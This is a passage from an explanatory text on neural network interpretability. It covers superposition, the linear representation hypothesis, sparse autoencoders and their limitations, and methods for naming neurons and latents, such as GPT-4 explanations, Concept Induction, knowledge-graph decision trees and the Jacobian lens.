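If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then **h** is (1, 0). With **b** at zero, the three features read back as 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two −0.5s are errors, called *interference*, caused by the directions overlapping. The nonlinearity turns both into 0, so the network recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly. The same happens when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is active.

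Neither unit has a clear meaning, though. The second unit, for example, is at 0.87 for feature 2 and −0.87 for feature 3.

The trouble starts when two features are active at once:

| Active features | **h** | Read back | After *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the network recovers each at half its value. When three are active, their directions cancel out, and the network's activations are the same as for an input with no active features.

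Superposition therefore helps only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is inactive most of the time. Suppose each of the three features has a value of 0 or 1 and is active 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are active together in about 0.7% of cases, and the average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. A network that represented features 1 and 2 with one unit each and left out feature 3 would have an error of 0.05. But if each feature is active half the time, superposition has an error of 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from leaving out feature 3.

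Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions to represent five features, some more important than others. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without a nonlinearity never used superposition and kept only the most important features.

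The pentagon also shows why the offset **b** matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature has a value of 1, each of its neighbours reads back as 0.31. This is positive, so *g* doesn't remove it. An offset of −0.31 removes it, but also lowers the active feature from 1 to 0.69.

A layer with *n* neurons can fit only *n* directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

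### How far the toy model carries over

These experiments prove that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the polysemantic units in real networks. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features. Real features often occur together, as fur and tails do, and the table above shows that interference does the most damage in that case.

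Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors, offered a rival explanation in 2026. He argued that units that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern that people fail to recognise. In his example, a unit's pattern grows from the letters "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the unit polysemantic. His explanation is plausible for some units, but it is hard to see what pattern could connect cats' legs with the fronts of cars.

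### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

The toy model stores features as directions because its designers built it that way. That real networks do the same is a hypothesis, usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

**a** = *x*₁**w**₁ + *x*₂**w**₂ + *x*₃**w**₃ + …

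Elhage and colleagues divide it into two assumptions:

- *Decomposability*: the activations break down into features that a researcher can understand one at a time, because the meaning of one doesn't depend on the values of the others.
- *Linearity*: each feature has its own direction.

A network could satisfy the first assumption without the second. For example, a layer could use a single unit to output 1 for a cat, 2 for a dog and 3 for a car. The output identifies the object, but "dog" has no direction of its own, so a weighted sum can't pick out the dogs.

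One argument for linearity is that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so it can use a feature stored as a direction in a single step. Word embeddings also provide evidence, since subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) say in *From superposition to sparse codes* that recent evidence suggests networks overlay concepts linearly despite their nonlinear designs.

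The hypothesis is difficult to refute, because whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and nobody has a firm definition. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as properties people understand, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. Some features may also need more than one direction, as the curve manifold suggests.

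### Inside a sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is true, a program can look for the directions without labels. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records one layer's activations, and trains a second, smaller network to reconstruct them, leaving the original network unchanged.

The *encoder* takes an activation vector **a** and computes an activation for every latent:

**z** = *g*(*W*ₑ(**a** − **b**) + **b**ₑ)

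Here **b** centres the activations and **b**ₑ is a set of offsets, which act as thresholds. There are usually many more latents than units.

The *decoder* then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions, which are the columns of *W*𝒹:

**â** = *W*𝒹**z** + **b**

Training adjusts both sets of weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (sum of squared differences between **a** and **â**) + *λ* × (sum of the latents' activations)

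The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger *λ* leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions normally have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making its directions longer and its latents' activations smaller. Some designs use a hard limit instead of a penalty. A *TopK* autoencoder, for instance, keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

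Sparsity is necessary because a dictionary larger than the layer could otherwise copy the activations without explaining them. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that each latent stands for one feature, as the three-feature example shows. Suppose a dictionary has four latents, one for each feature's direction and a fourth for (0.5, 0.87), which lies halfway between features 1 and 2. Each latent computes *g*(2*m* − 1), where *m* measures how far the activations point along its direction.

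If only feature 1 is active, the four values of *m* are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The latents output 1, 0, 0, 0, and the decoder reconstructs the activations (1, 0) exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the values of *m* are 0.5, 0.5, −1 and 1. Only the fourth latent is active, and the reconstruction is again exact. The loss is *λ*, because one latent has an activation of 1.

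A person would probably prefer to describe this input as feature 1 plus feature 2. That also gives a perfect reconstruction, since (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). But it uses two latents at 1 each, so the loss is 2*λ*. Training will therefore favour a latent for the combination if the dictionary has room for it.

*Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of annotated song lyrics by one of the researchers behind AxBench, points out that the sparsity penalty depends only on the total activation. The penalty is the same whether a concept activates one latent at 1 or two latents at 0.5 each. Even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed level of sparsity, the data don't determine a single correct dictionary.

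### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to a layer of 512 units in a small language model. They extracted more than 4,000 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal text and Hebrew script. In 2024 they moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified this latent, the model brought up the bridge in its answers.

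*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used an SAE to recover curve detectors that a unit-by-unit search would not have found. This was a small but informative test, because researchers already knew which angles were missing.

These results drew many researchers to the method. *Methodological disaster zone* argues that people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, and that the experimental evidence never justified doing so.

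### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, a dictionary splits what people treat as one concept across several latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird's striped belly. One latent may respond to stripes and another to the belly, so neither matches "striped belly" well, although together they contain all the information.

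In *feature absorption*, a latent for a general concept is inactive in some specific cases, and a more specific latent is active instead. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a dictionary of about 4,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent responded to tokens (words or pieces of words) with an "s" near the start. But it was inactive for 682 tokens that begin with "s", so anyone who used it to find such tokens would miss these without knowing it. For 306 of them, a latent for "st" was active instead.

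The sparsity penalty helps explain why this happens. Suppose a layer represents "s" as (1, 0) and a following "t" as (0, 1), so that "st" is (1, 1). Two latents would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the activations equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The general "s" latent can then stay inactive.

Zhang and colleagues think that absorption is often an overlap between two learned concepts, although researchers usually describe it as a specific concept taking over part of a general one. In almost every case they examined, the absorbing latent was neither broader nor narrower than the general one, and half of its tokens didn't begin with the relevant letter. For example, the "st" latent was also active for "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s". Neither latent had learned exactly the concept the researchers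 had in mind.

### Different seeds and random networks

If a dictionary lists the features that a network uses, training it again should produce roughly the same list. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents, and only about 30% of them appeared in both. The rest aren't necessarily meaningless, since two dictionaries might split the same concepts differently or cover different parts of a much longer list. Still, the dictionary from a single run can't be treated as the definitive list of the network's concepts.

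A second check is to train SAEs on language models with random weights, which can't have learned anything. Researchers who did this found that the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish the resulting latents from those of trained models, possibly because text already has the kind of structure SAEs find and a random network largely preserves it. A random network still gives the word "Paris" different activations from the word "cheese", so a latent for "Paris" is little evidence of what training achieved. Some latents of trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but they couldn't be identified from the average scores.

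### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported results on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that weren't in their training data. Probes that used only a few SAE latents did worse, particularly on those new kinds of prompt. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

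This agrees with the comparisons in *AxBench* and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where supervised methods also did better. It is evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts that researchers can already label, but much weaker evidence against using them to find concepts that nobody has thought of. *Methodological disaster zone* questions whether SAEs are good at discovery either. The size of the dictionary is fixed in advance, and if a concept doesn't appear in it, the researcher can't tell whether the network lacks the concept or the dictionary missed it. It also estimates that the computing power to train GemmaScope, a published collection of dictionaries, would cost more than $200,000, while training thousands of small probes would be cheaper.

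### Matching latents to human labels

Klotz and colleagues directly measured how well SAE latents match human concepts. They trained four kinds of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The photographs came from two datasets, one of birds labelled for 312 attributes such as leg colour, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

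For each attribute, they used the F1 score to find the latent whose active photographs best matched the photographs with that attribute. They also tried groups of up to three latents, counting the attribute as present if any latent in the group was active. Larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE.

Groups of latents consistently matched concepts better than single latents did, as expected if SAEs split concepts. On the bird photographs, however, every kind of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations. The rule for combining latents may explain a small part of this gap. It counts a concept as present when any latent in the group is active, which works for a concept that has split into several kinds, such as thin and thick stripes, but not for "striped belly", which needs the stripes latent and the belly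 latent to be active together.

A latent can also match a concept because it responds to things that often appear with that concept. The four photographs that most activated one latent matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect. For example, an image editor gave a bird a different belly pattern or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

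If an edit changes a bird's belly from solid to striped, a latent for "striped" should switch on and a latent for "solid" should switch off. The score adds the two effects, so it would be 2 if the latents responded perfectly on every pair of bird pictures and 0 if they did not respond to the edits. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. Several established measures failed the same check, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

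For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is sensible for collections of this kind. However, their largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, so the result may not apply to dictionaries with millions.

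Some of the errors came from the labels and others from the latents. For "striped breast", the latents were right about a photograph that a person had mislabelled. Another group of latents matched "orange upperparts", but three of the four photographs that activated it most strongly showed birds that were orange underneath.

### Concepts as sets of examples

Zhang and colleagues avoid doubtful labels by choosing concepts that clearly either apply to an input or don't, such as "begins with b". They define a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and ask how far this set overlaps with the set of inputs that activate each latent. A latent *detects* a concept if it activates on every input in the concept's set, but *separates* it only if it also activates on no others.

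They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the latent approximately matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". These latents seemed to detect something closer to "the letter near the start".

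The difference might not show up in an ordinary test on held-out tokens. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on that test, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

The dictionaries didn't preserve the relations between human concepts either. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so the first set lies inside the second. Of 58,104 such pairs of concepts, only 0.8% had latents with the same relation. In 39%, both concepts had the same latent.

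Combining latents can identify a concept more accurately than using one alone. In a set of photographs that included tench, a kind of fish, the best single latent in one SAE had an F1 score of 0.446 for "tench". When Zhang and colleagues counted a photograph only if five latents were active together, the score rose to 0.768. Each latent was too broad on its own, but requiring all five excluded some of its mistakes. Combining latents doesn't always help, because it misses any photograph of a tench that fails to activate even one of the five. For 12 of the 15 concepts in their image and text data, the best score across both types of SAE they tested came from a single latent in a TopK autoencoder.

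The language results come from a spelling task, which may be a poor guide to concepts such as "deception" or "striped". Zhang and colleagues also found some structure that people would recognise. When most of one latent's tokens also belonged to another fairly specific latent, the broader latent stood for a more general term in 70% of cases. For instance, "Reuters" and "CNN" came under news media.

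### The latents that matter most

Averages over a dictionary weight all latents equally, although some are active far more than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 latents. It ranked latents by *dominance*, their average share of the total activation on an input. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the total activation, even though the dictionaries had thousands of latents.

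A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples that strongly activated it. Using only this description, a language model judge then ranked three new examples by how strongly it expected them to activate the latent. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six. The judge was correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

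That difference is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven types of SAE. But it is unwelcome, because the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are the ones people would most like to understand. Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in artificial data with known concepts, which didn't require a language model as judge. The accuracy is also fairly low for both groups. More than a third of the time, the description wasn't good enough to put three examples in order.

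Dominant latents were also more often redundant, meaning their decoder directions were nearly the same as those of other latents. For example, in a dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another mostly on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Yet when Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations, both made the word "aim" more likely, and their overall effects on the output were very similar. Someone who named the latents from the text that activates them would give them different names and miss that their effects are almost the same.

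### Why some researchers continue

The main argument for SAEs is still that they don't need a list of concepts. A probe for "harmful intent" requires examples of it, whereas a dictionary can reveal something nobody had considered. Some supporters also dispute the negative results, as in a 2026 reply to *AxBench* titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

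Others accept the failures and propose using or building dictionaries differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating latents as reusable conditions that researchers can combine, instead of expecting one latent per human concept. When they trained SAEs without pictures of tench, combinations of latents could still partly detect tench. They also propose dictionaries whose structure allows concepts to overlap. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the dominant latents separately before relying on a dictionary to explain a model's behaviour.

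These responses are reasonable, but they give up some of the method's original appeal, which was that a researcher could read a network's concepts off a list. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, Anthropic itself seemed to move on in March 2025 to related methods such as *transcoders*, which learn a sparse imitation of what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Some researchers have gone back to studying ordinary units. After changing its search method in two ways, one group found circuits of these units that were as sparse as circuits of SAE latents and explained the model's behaviour equally well.

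## Putting names to what is found

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are identified only by number. If a researcher sees that latent 3,127 is active on some passages and not on others, she still has to work out what the passages that activate it have in common. She can describe it herself, have a language model write the description, or take the words from a knowledge base. In each case the description is a guess, and it needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

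### Describing a unit and scoring the description

The usual procedure starts with the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. A person or a language model looks at them and proposes a description. Then a judge uses only the description to predict the unit's activations on new inputs, and the researcher compares these predictions with the real activations.

How well a description scores depends heavily on which new inputs are used to test it. Suppose the passages that most activate a unit in a language model are all about lemons, limes and grapefruit, and a researcher describes the unit as "citrus fruit". The researcher tests this description on two of the words that activate the unit most strongly, "lemon" and "lime", and two random words, "bread" and "chair". The judge predicts 10 for citrus fruit and 0 for everything else. The correlation between the predictions and the activations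 is above 0.99. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

She then adds words from the middle of the range, and one more citrus fruit:

| Word | Activation | Prediction from "citrus fruit" | Prediction from "sour food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| lime | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| vinegar | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| yoghurt | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| pickle | 4 | 0 | 10 |
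| orange | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation drops to 0.51 for "citrus fruit" but is 0.85 for "sour food". The four-word test couldn't distinguish the two descriptions because they make the same predictions for all four words.

"Sour food" isn't quite right either, because it doesn't explain why lemons activate the unit more than vinegar does. "Sour food, above all lemons and limes" would score higher. But a researcher who keeps adding qualifications ends up with a list of examples instead of a concept.

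### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to score them. They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons (units) of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and summarised the results in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers gave GPT-4 passages of text along with a neuron's activations, had it write a description and then simulate the activations from that description, and compared the simulation with the real activations. The prompt listed one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation, according to the research group EleutherAI.

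Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI takes this score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. In the invented case, "citrus fruit" explained that part of the behaviour correctly. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting.

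A score may be low because GPT-4 wrote a bad description, because it simulated the neuron badly from a good one, or because the neuron is polysemantic and has no short description. The researchers found evidence of bad descriptions, since people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Scores also rose when they used larger models to write the descriptions, or had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise a description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Trying counterexamples would suit the citrus case, because oranges and vinegar are obvious ones to test against "citrus fruit".

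Even an explanation with a perfect score would not show what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

### All and only

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on *all and only* the text that refers to a given concept. "Citrus fruit" fails on both counts, since the unit barely responds to "orange" and does respond to "vinegar". They also intervened on the neurons to test whether they have a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident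 had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

This result is worse than OpenAI's scores suggest, but the two results don't conflict. A simulated neuron can closely match the real one on passages that mostly come from the top of its activation range, even if the description is wrong about many other passages. The stricter test is the relevant one for someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector.

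### Cheaper descriptions and newer scores

OpenAI described its procedure as quite compute-intensive. EleutherAI later built a cheaper one for sparse autoencoders, and estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. EleutherAI also reported that the language models' explanations were similar to those people found, a better result than GPT-4's in 2023.

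Some newer studies don't simulate every activation. In Zhang and Wang's 2026 study of dominant latents, the judge only had to rank three examples, and it still got the order wrong more than a third of the time.

A ranking test rewards different things from a simulation. Given "lemon", "vinegar" and "chair", a judge who sees the description "citrus fruit" knows that lemon comes first but has to guess the order of the other two, while a judge who sees "sour food" knows that chair comes last but has to guess between lemon and vinegar. Each will get the full order right half the time, although "sour food" had a much higher correlation in the simulation. Only the longer description, which mentions lemons and limes, gives the judge the whole order. The scores of 2023 and 2026 therefore can't show how much descriptions have improved. Measuring that would require running the same test on descriptions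 from both years.

### One neuron and two million classes

A language model that names units is itself a network that nobody fully understands. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) wanted a method whose steps a person could follow, so in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* they used *Concept Induction*, a technique from the study of formal knowledge bases. Given a set of positive examples and a set of negative ones, it searches a knowledge base for a class that includes all the positives and none of the negatives.

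Their network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. They examined a late layer of 64 neurons using 1,370 photographs in which people had labelled the objects. They never gave the network these labels. A program matched each label to a class with exactly the same name in a hierarchy of about two million classes, which two of the researchers had helped derive from Wikipedia.

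The hierarchy lets the program find a name that is not a label on any of the photographs. A later tutorial, Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues' *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the example of a neuron that is active for cars, trucks and motorcycles but not for bicycles or pedestrians. The program can go up the hierarchy from the first three classes and return "motor vehicle".

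Neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90. The photographs that activated it to at least 80% of this, or 8.72, became the positive examples. Those that activated it to 20% or less, or 2.18, became the negative ones. The program ranked candidate classes by their *coverage*:

coverage = (positives in the class + negatives outside it) ÷ (all positives and negatives)

The best class was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

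A label can have high coverage without describing what activates the neuron. If a neuron has 10 positive examples and 990 negative ones, a class that contains none of them is wrong about every positive but still has a coverage of 0.99. Every active neuron in the layer got a label with a coverage above 0.96, including neuron 58, which the program labelled "plank, casserole" with a coverage of 0.998. When the researchers tested that label on new pictures, fewer than 4% of them activated the neuron.

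The researchers tested each label on new pictures from a Google image search for that label. For "cross_walk" they collected 233 pictures and used 186 to check the label. Of these, 165 (88.7%) activated neuron 1, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found by searching for other neurons' labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron, so "cross_walk" passed, as did the labels of 19 other neurons.

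### What the crosswalk test establishes

It isn't clear how strongly a picture had to activate the neuron to count. The 2023 paper gives the threshold as 8.72, but this doesn't fit its other figures. It reports that 43 of the 47 remaining crosswalk pictures reached 8.72 in a final check, which would make the average activation at least 7.9, yet it gives the average as 4.17. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, says only that the pictures activate the neuron, which may mean any activation above zero.

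If so, the label has passed a useful test that the researchers didn't plan. They derived "cross_walk" from photographs at the top of the neuron's range and ignored those with activations between 2.18 and 8.72, but the label also fits pictures that activate the neuron to only about 40% of its maximum, a level at which the label "citrus fruit" failed.

The rule for confirming a label does not account for how often other pictures activate the neuron, so a neuron that was active for every picture would pass with any label. The researchers therefore also ran a statistical test of whether the label's own pictures activate the neuron more strongly than other pictures do. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 passed. "Building" failed because 81% of building pictures activated its neuron, but so did 73% of other pictures.

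But a neuron can show a statistically clear difference between photographs with and without a concept and still be a poor detector of that concept. Suppose one photograph in 100 shows a crosswalk, and neuron 1 is active for 89% of those and 29% of the rest. Then only about 3% of the photographs that activate it show a crosswalk. Among the activating photographs without a crosswalk, those the researchers looked at came from searches such as "road and car" and "fire_hydrant", so other parts of a road may activate the neuron too. "Street scene" might be a more accurate name, though nobody tested that name.

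The tutorial deals with this by attaching an error margin to each label. The margin compares the share of the label's own pictures that activate the neuron with the share of other pictures that do. The tutorial applies the method to a second scene network and confirms 32 of 64 labels, three of which then fail the statistical test. The two shares are 81% and 23% for a neuron labelled "crosswalk", and 99% and 78% for one labelled "fence", so the fence neuron looks better on the first share alone. Six of the 32 confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy_mountain", which is also one of the scenes the network learned to recognise, so some of these labels only repeat the names of the network's outputs.

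Dalal and colleagues also compared Concept Induction with GPT-4, which received the names of the objects in the positive and negative photographs and proposed what distinguished the two groups. GPT-4's labels passed the 80% test for 27 neurons, and 25 of those passed the statistical test, so it named more neurons than Concept Induction did. However, its 27 labels included only 14 different ones, while Concept Induction's 20 included 19. Dalal and colleagues prefer Concept Induction for this variety and because its reasoning can be inspected. The comparison wasn't quite equal, since GPT-4 received a much smaller set of negative examples.

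### Decision trees as definitions

Concept Induction usually produces a label of one or two words. The method in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (d'Aquin and Klochko, 2025) produces something closer to a definition, along with a score for how well it fits. It needs a *knowledge graph*, a collection of facts that link one thing to another, such as a painter to a movement and the movement to a century.

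They illustrate it with a network that reads painters' biographies and predicts whether a major museum exhibits their work. For each unit, they take the 20 painters who activate it most and the 20 who activate it least. They look up all 40 in DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia, and collect the facts within two links of each painter. Then they train a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no conditions on those facts, to separate the two groups. They allow at most three in a row.

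One tree first splits the painters by whether they belonged to the socialist realist movement, then splits those who didn't by when they lived and whether they had a connection with Romania. It puts 37 of the 40 painters (92.5%) in the right group. A unit in a later layer mainly separates Italian men from Spanish painters, with an accuracy of 95%. Each tree defines its unit in the vocabulary of the graph, and the tree's accuracy measures how interpretable the unit is to someone who has that vocabulary. A different graph could give the same unit a different definition and score.

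The units in these examples come from a *self-organising map*, not from the network itself. The map groups similar activation vectors and represents each group by a typical one. In a second experiment, d’Aquin and Klochko compared these maps with sparse autoencoders and with the ordinary units of a network that predicts the energy a material releases or absorbs when it forms from its atoms. For trees with a single condition, the average accuracy in each layer was 74% to 81% for ordinary units, 78% to 87% for the maps and 78% to 84% for the autoencoders. The conditions often concerned the number of different elements in the material, or how much energy its atoms gain or lose when they take on an electron.

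These accuracies are probably too high. The method builds each tree from 40 examples, and the paper doesn't describe a test on any others. Suppose a graph has 200 facts that are irrelevant to a unit, each true of a random half of the 40 examples. There is about a 96% chance that at least one of them will sort at least 28 correctly, an accuracy of 70% or more. So a score of 74% may be only weak evidence that a tree describes its unit.

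The comparison with ordinary units is also uneven. The averages cover the best 16 trees for each layer and method, because the smallest layer had only 16 units. In that layer, the average for ordinary units includes all of them, while the autoencoder's includes the best 16 of 48 and the map's the best 16 of 25. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from this selection. Building the trees on one set of examples and scoring them on another would be an easy remedy for both problems.

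D'Aquin and Klochko point out that if a tree fails, the unit may be meaningless or the graph may be incomplete. They think the cases where the graph is incomplete could be the most valuable, because these would show experts which facts to add.

### Justifying an output with an ontology

de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), go from names to activations instead. They begin with an *ontology*, a formal list of concepts and the logical relations between them, and look for each concept in the network. Their test case is a set of simple drawings of trains. One network learned to recognise "type B" trains, which the ontology defines as follows:

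- A type B train is a passenger train or a long freight train.
- A long freight train is both a long train and a freight train.
- A freight train is any train with at least two freight wagons.

The network was trained only on drawings labeled "type B" or "not type B". To find out whether it had formed the other concepts, the researchers trained a probe for each one, called a *mapping network*, which was either a single unit or a small three-layer network.

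For one drawing that the main network classified as type B, the mapping networks identified the train as long and as a freight train, but not as a passenger train. A logic program then combined these outputs with the ontology. The train is long and a freight train, so it is a long freight train and therefore type B. Three main networks were tested on 1,000 drawings each, and for 86% to 94% of drawings, all the justifications the program found were correct.

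Concepts relevant to a network's task were generally easier for the mapping networks to extract than irrelevant ones. The concept of a wagon with an open roof was irrelevant to all three networks' tasks, and the mapping networks couldn't extract it from any of them. This serves as a control, because mapping networks powerful enough to recognise any concept unaided should have recognised open roofs too. Some concepts were concentrated in very few activations. For "empty train", two activations out of 10,480 were enough for 99% accuracy, whereas "passenger train" needed more than 1,000.

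The justifications look very much like MYCIN's, but MYCIN printed the rules it had used to reach its conclusion. Here, the network reaches its conclusion by arithmetic, and a separate program then finds rules that would lead to the same one. The rules and the network could agree on every drawing even if the network never combined "long" and "freight" in this way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the justifications plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its result, and compare them to the reasons people give for a choice after they have made it.

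### Reading activations as words

All the methods so far name a unit after the inputs that activate it. Because a language model's output is made of words, a researcher can also name an activation after the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

For each token of text, a transformer language model keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine what it writes next. The *logit lens*, an older method, applies the same table to the residual stream at an earlier layer. It works well in later layers but poorly in earlier ones, possibly because they arrange the same information differently.

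Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how much a small change to each number **h** in an earlier layer changes each number **h**′ in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Then they average the results over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂**h**′/∂**h**

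word scores = *W* × *J* × **h**

*W* is the model's own table, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The average matters because in any single prompt an activation may affect the output for reasons specific to that prompt.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the table takes the score for "seven" from the first and the score for "wall" from the second. If the layers in between swap the two numbers, an earlier activation of (0, 3) arrives at the last layer as (3, 0). The logit lens leaves out the swap, so it scores "wall" higher. The Jacobian lens multiplies by *J*, which includes the swap, so it scores "seven" higher.

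In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". In the earlier layers, the lens gave words such as "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it gave "edly", the rest of the word. Neither "nine" nor "seven" appeared in the prompt or the answer.

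### Swapping one word for another

A list like this is easy to believe, so it needs a test. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the part of the activations along the lens's direction for "Soccer" with an equal amount along the direction for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

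This success is unsurprising, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on the output. A further experiment is more informative because it starts from a different measurement. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap, swapping the first part succeeded 59% of the time and swapping the remainder succeeded 5% of the time.

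So the lens finds the part of a concept's representation that the model uses when it names the concept. It doesn't describe the other 93%, which may play a large part in computations that never lead to a word. In another experiment, the model had to predict the next word of a passage in the past tense. It used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the same passage was used with a prompt about when the events took place. The absence of a word from the lens therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

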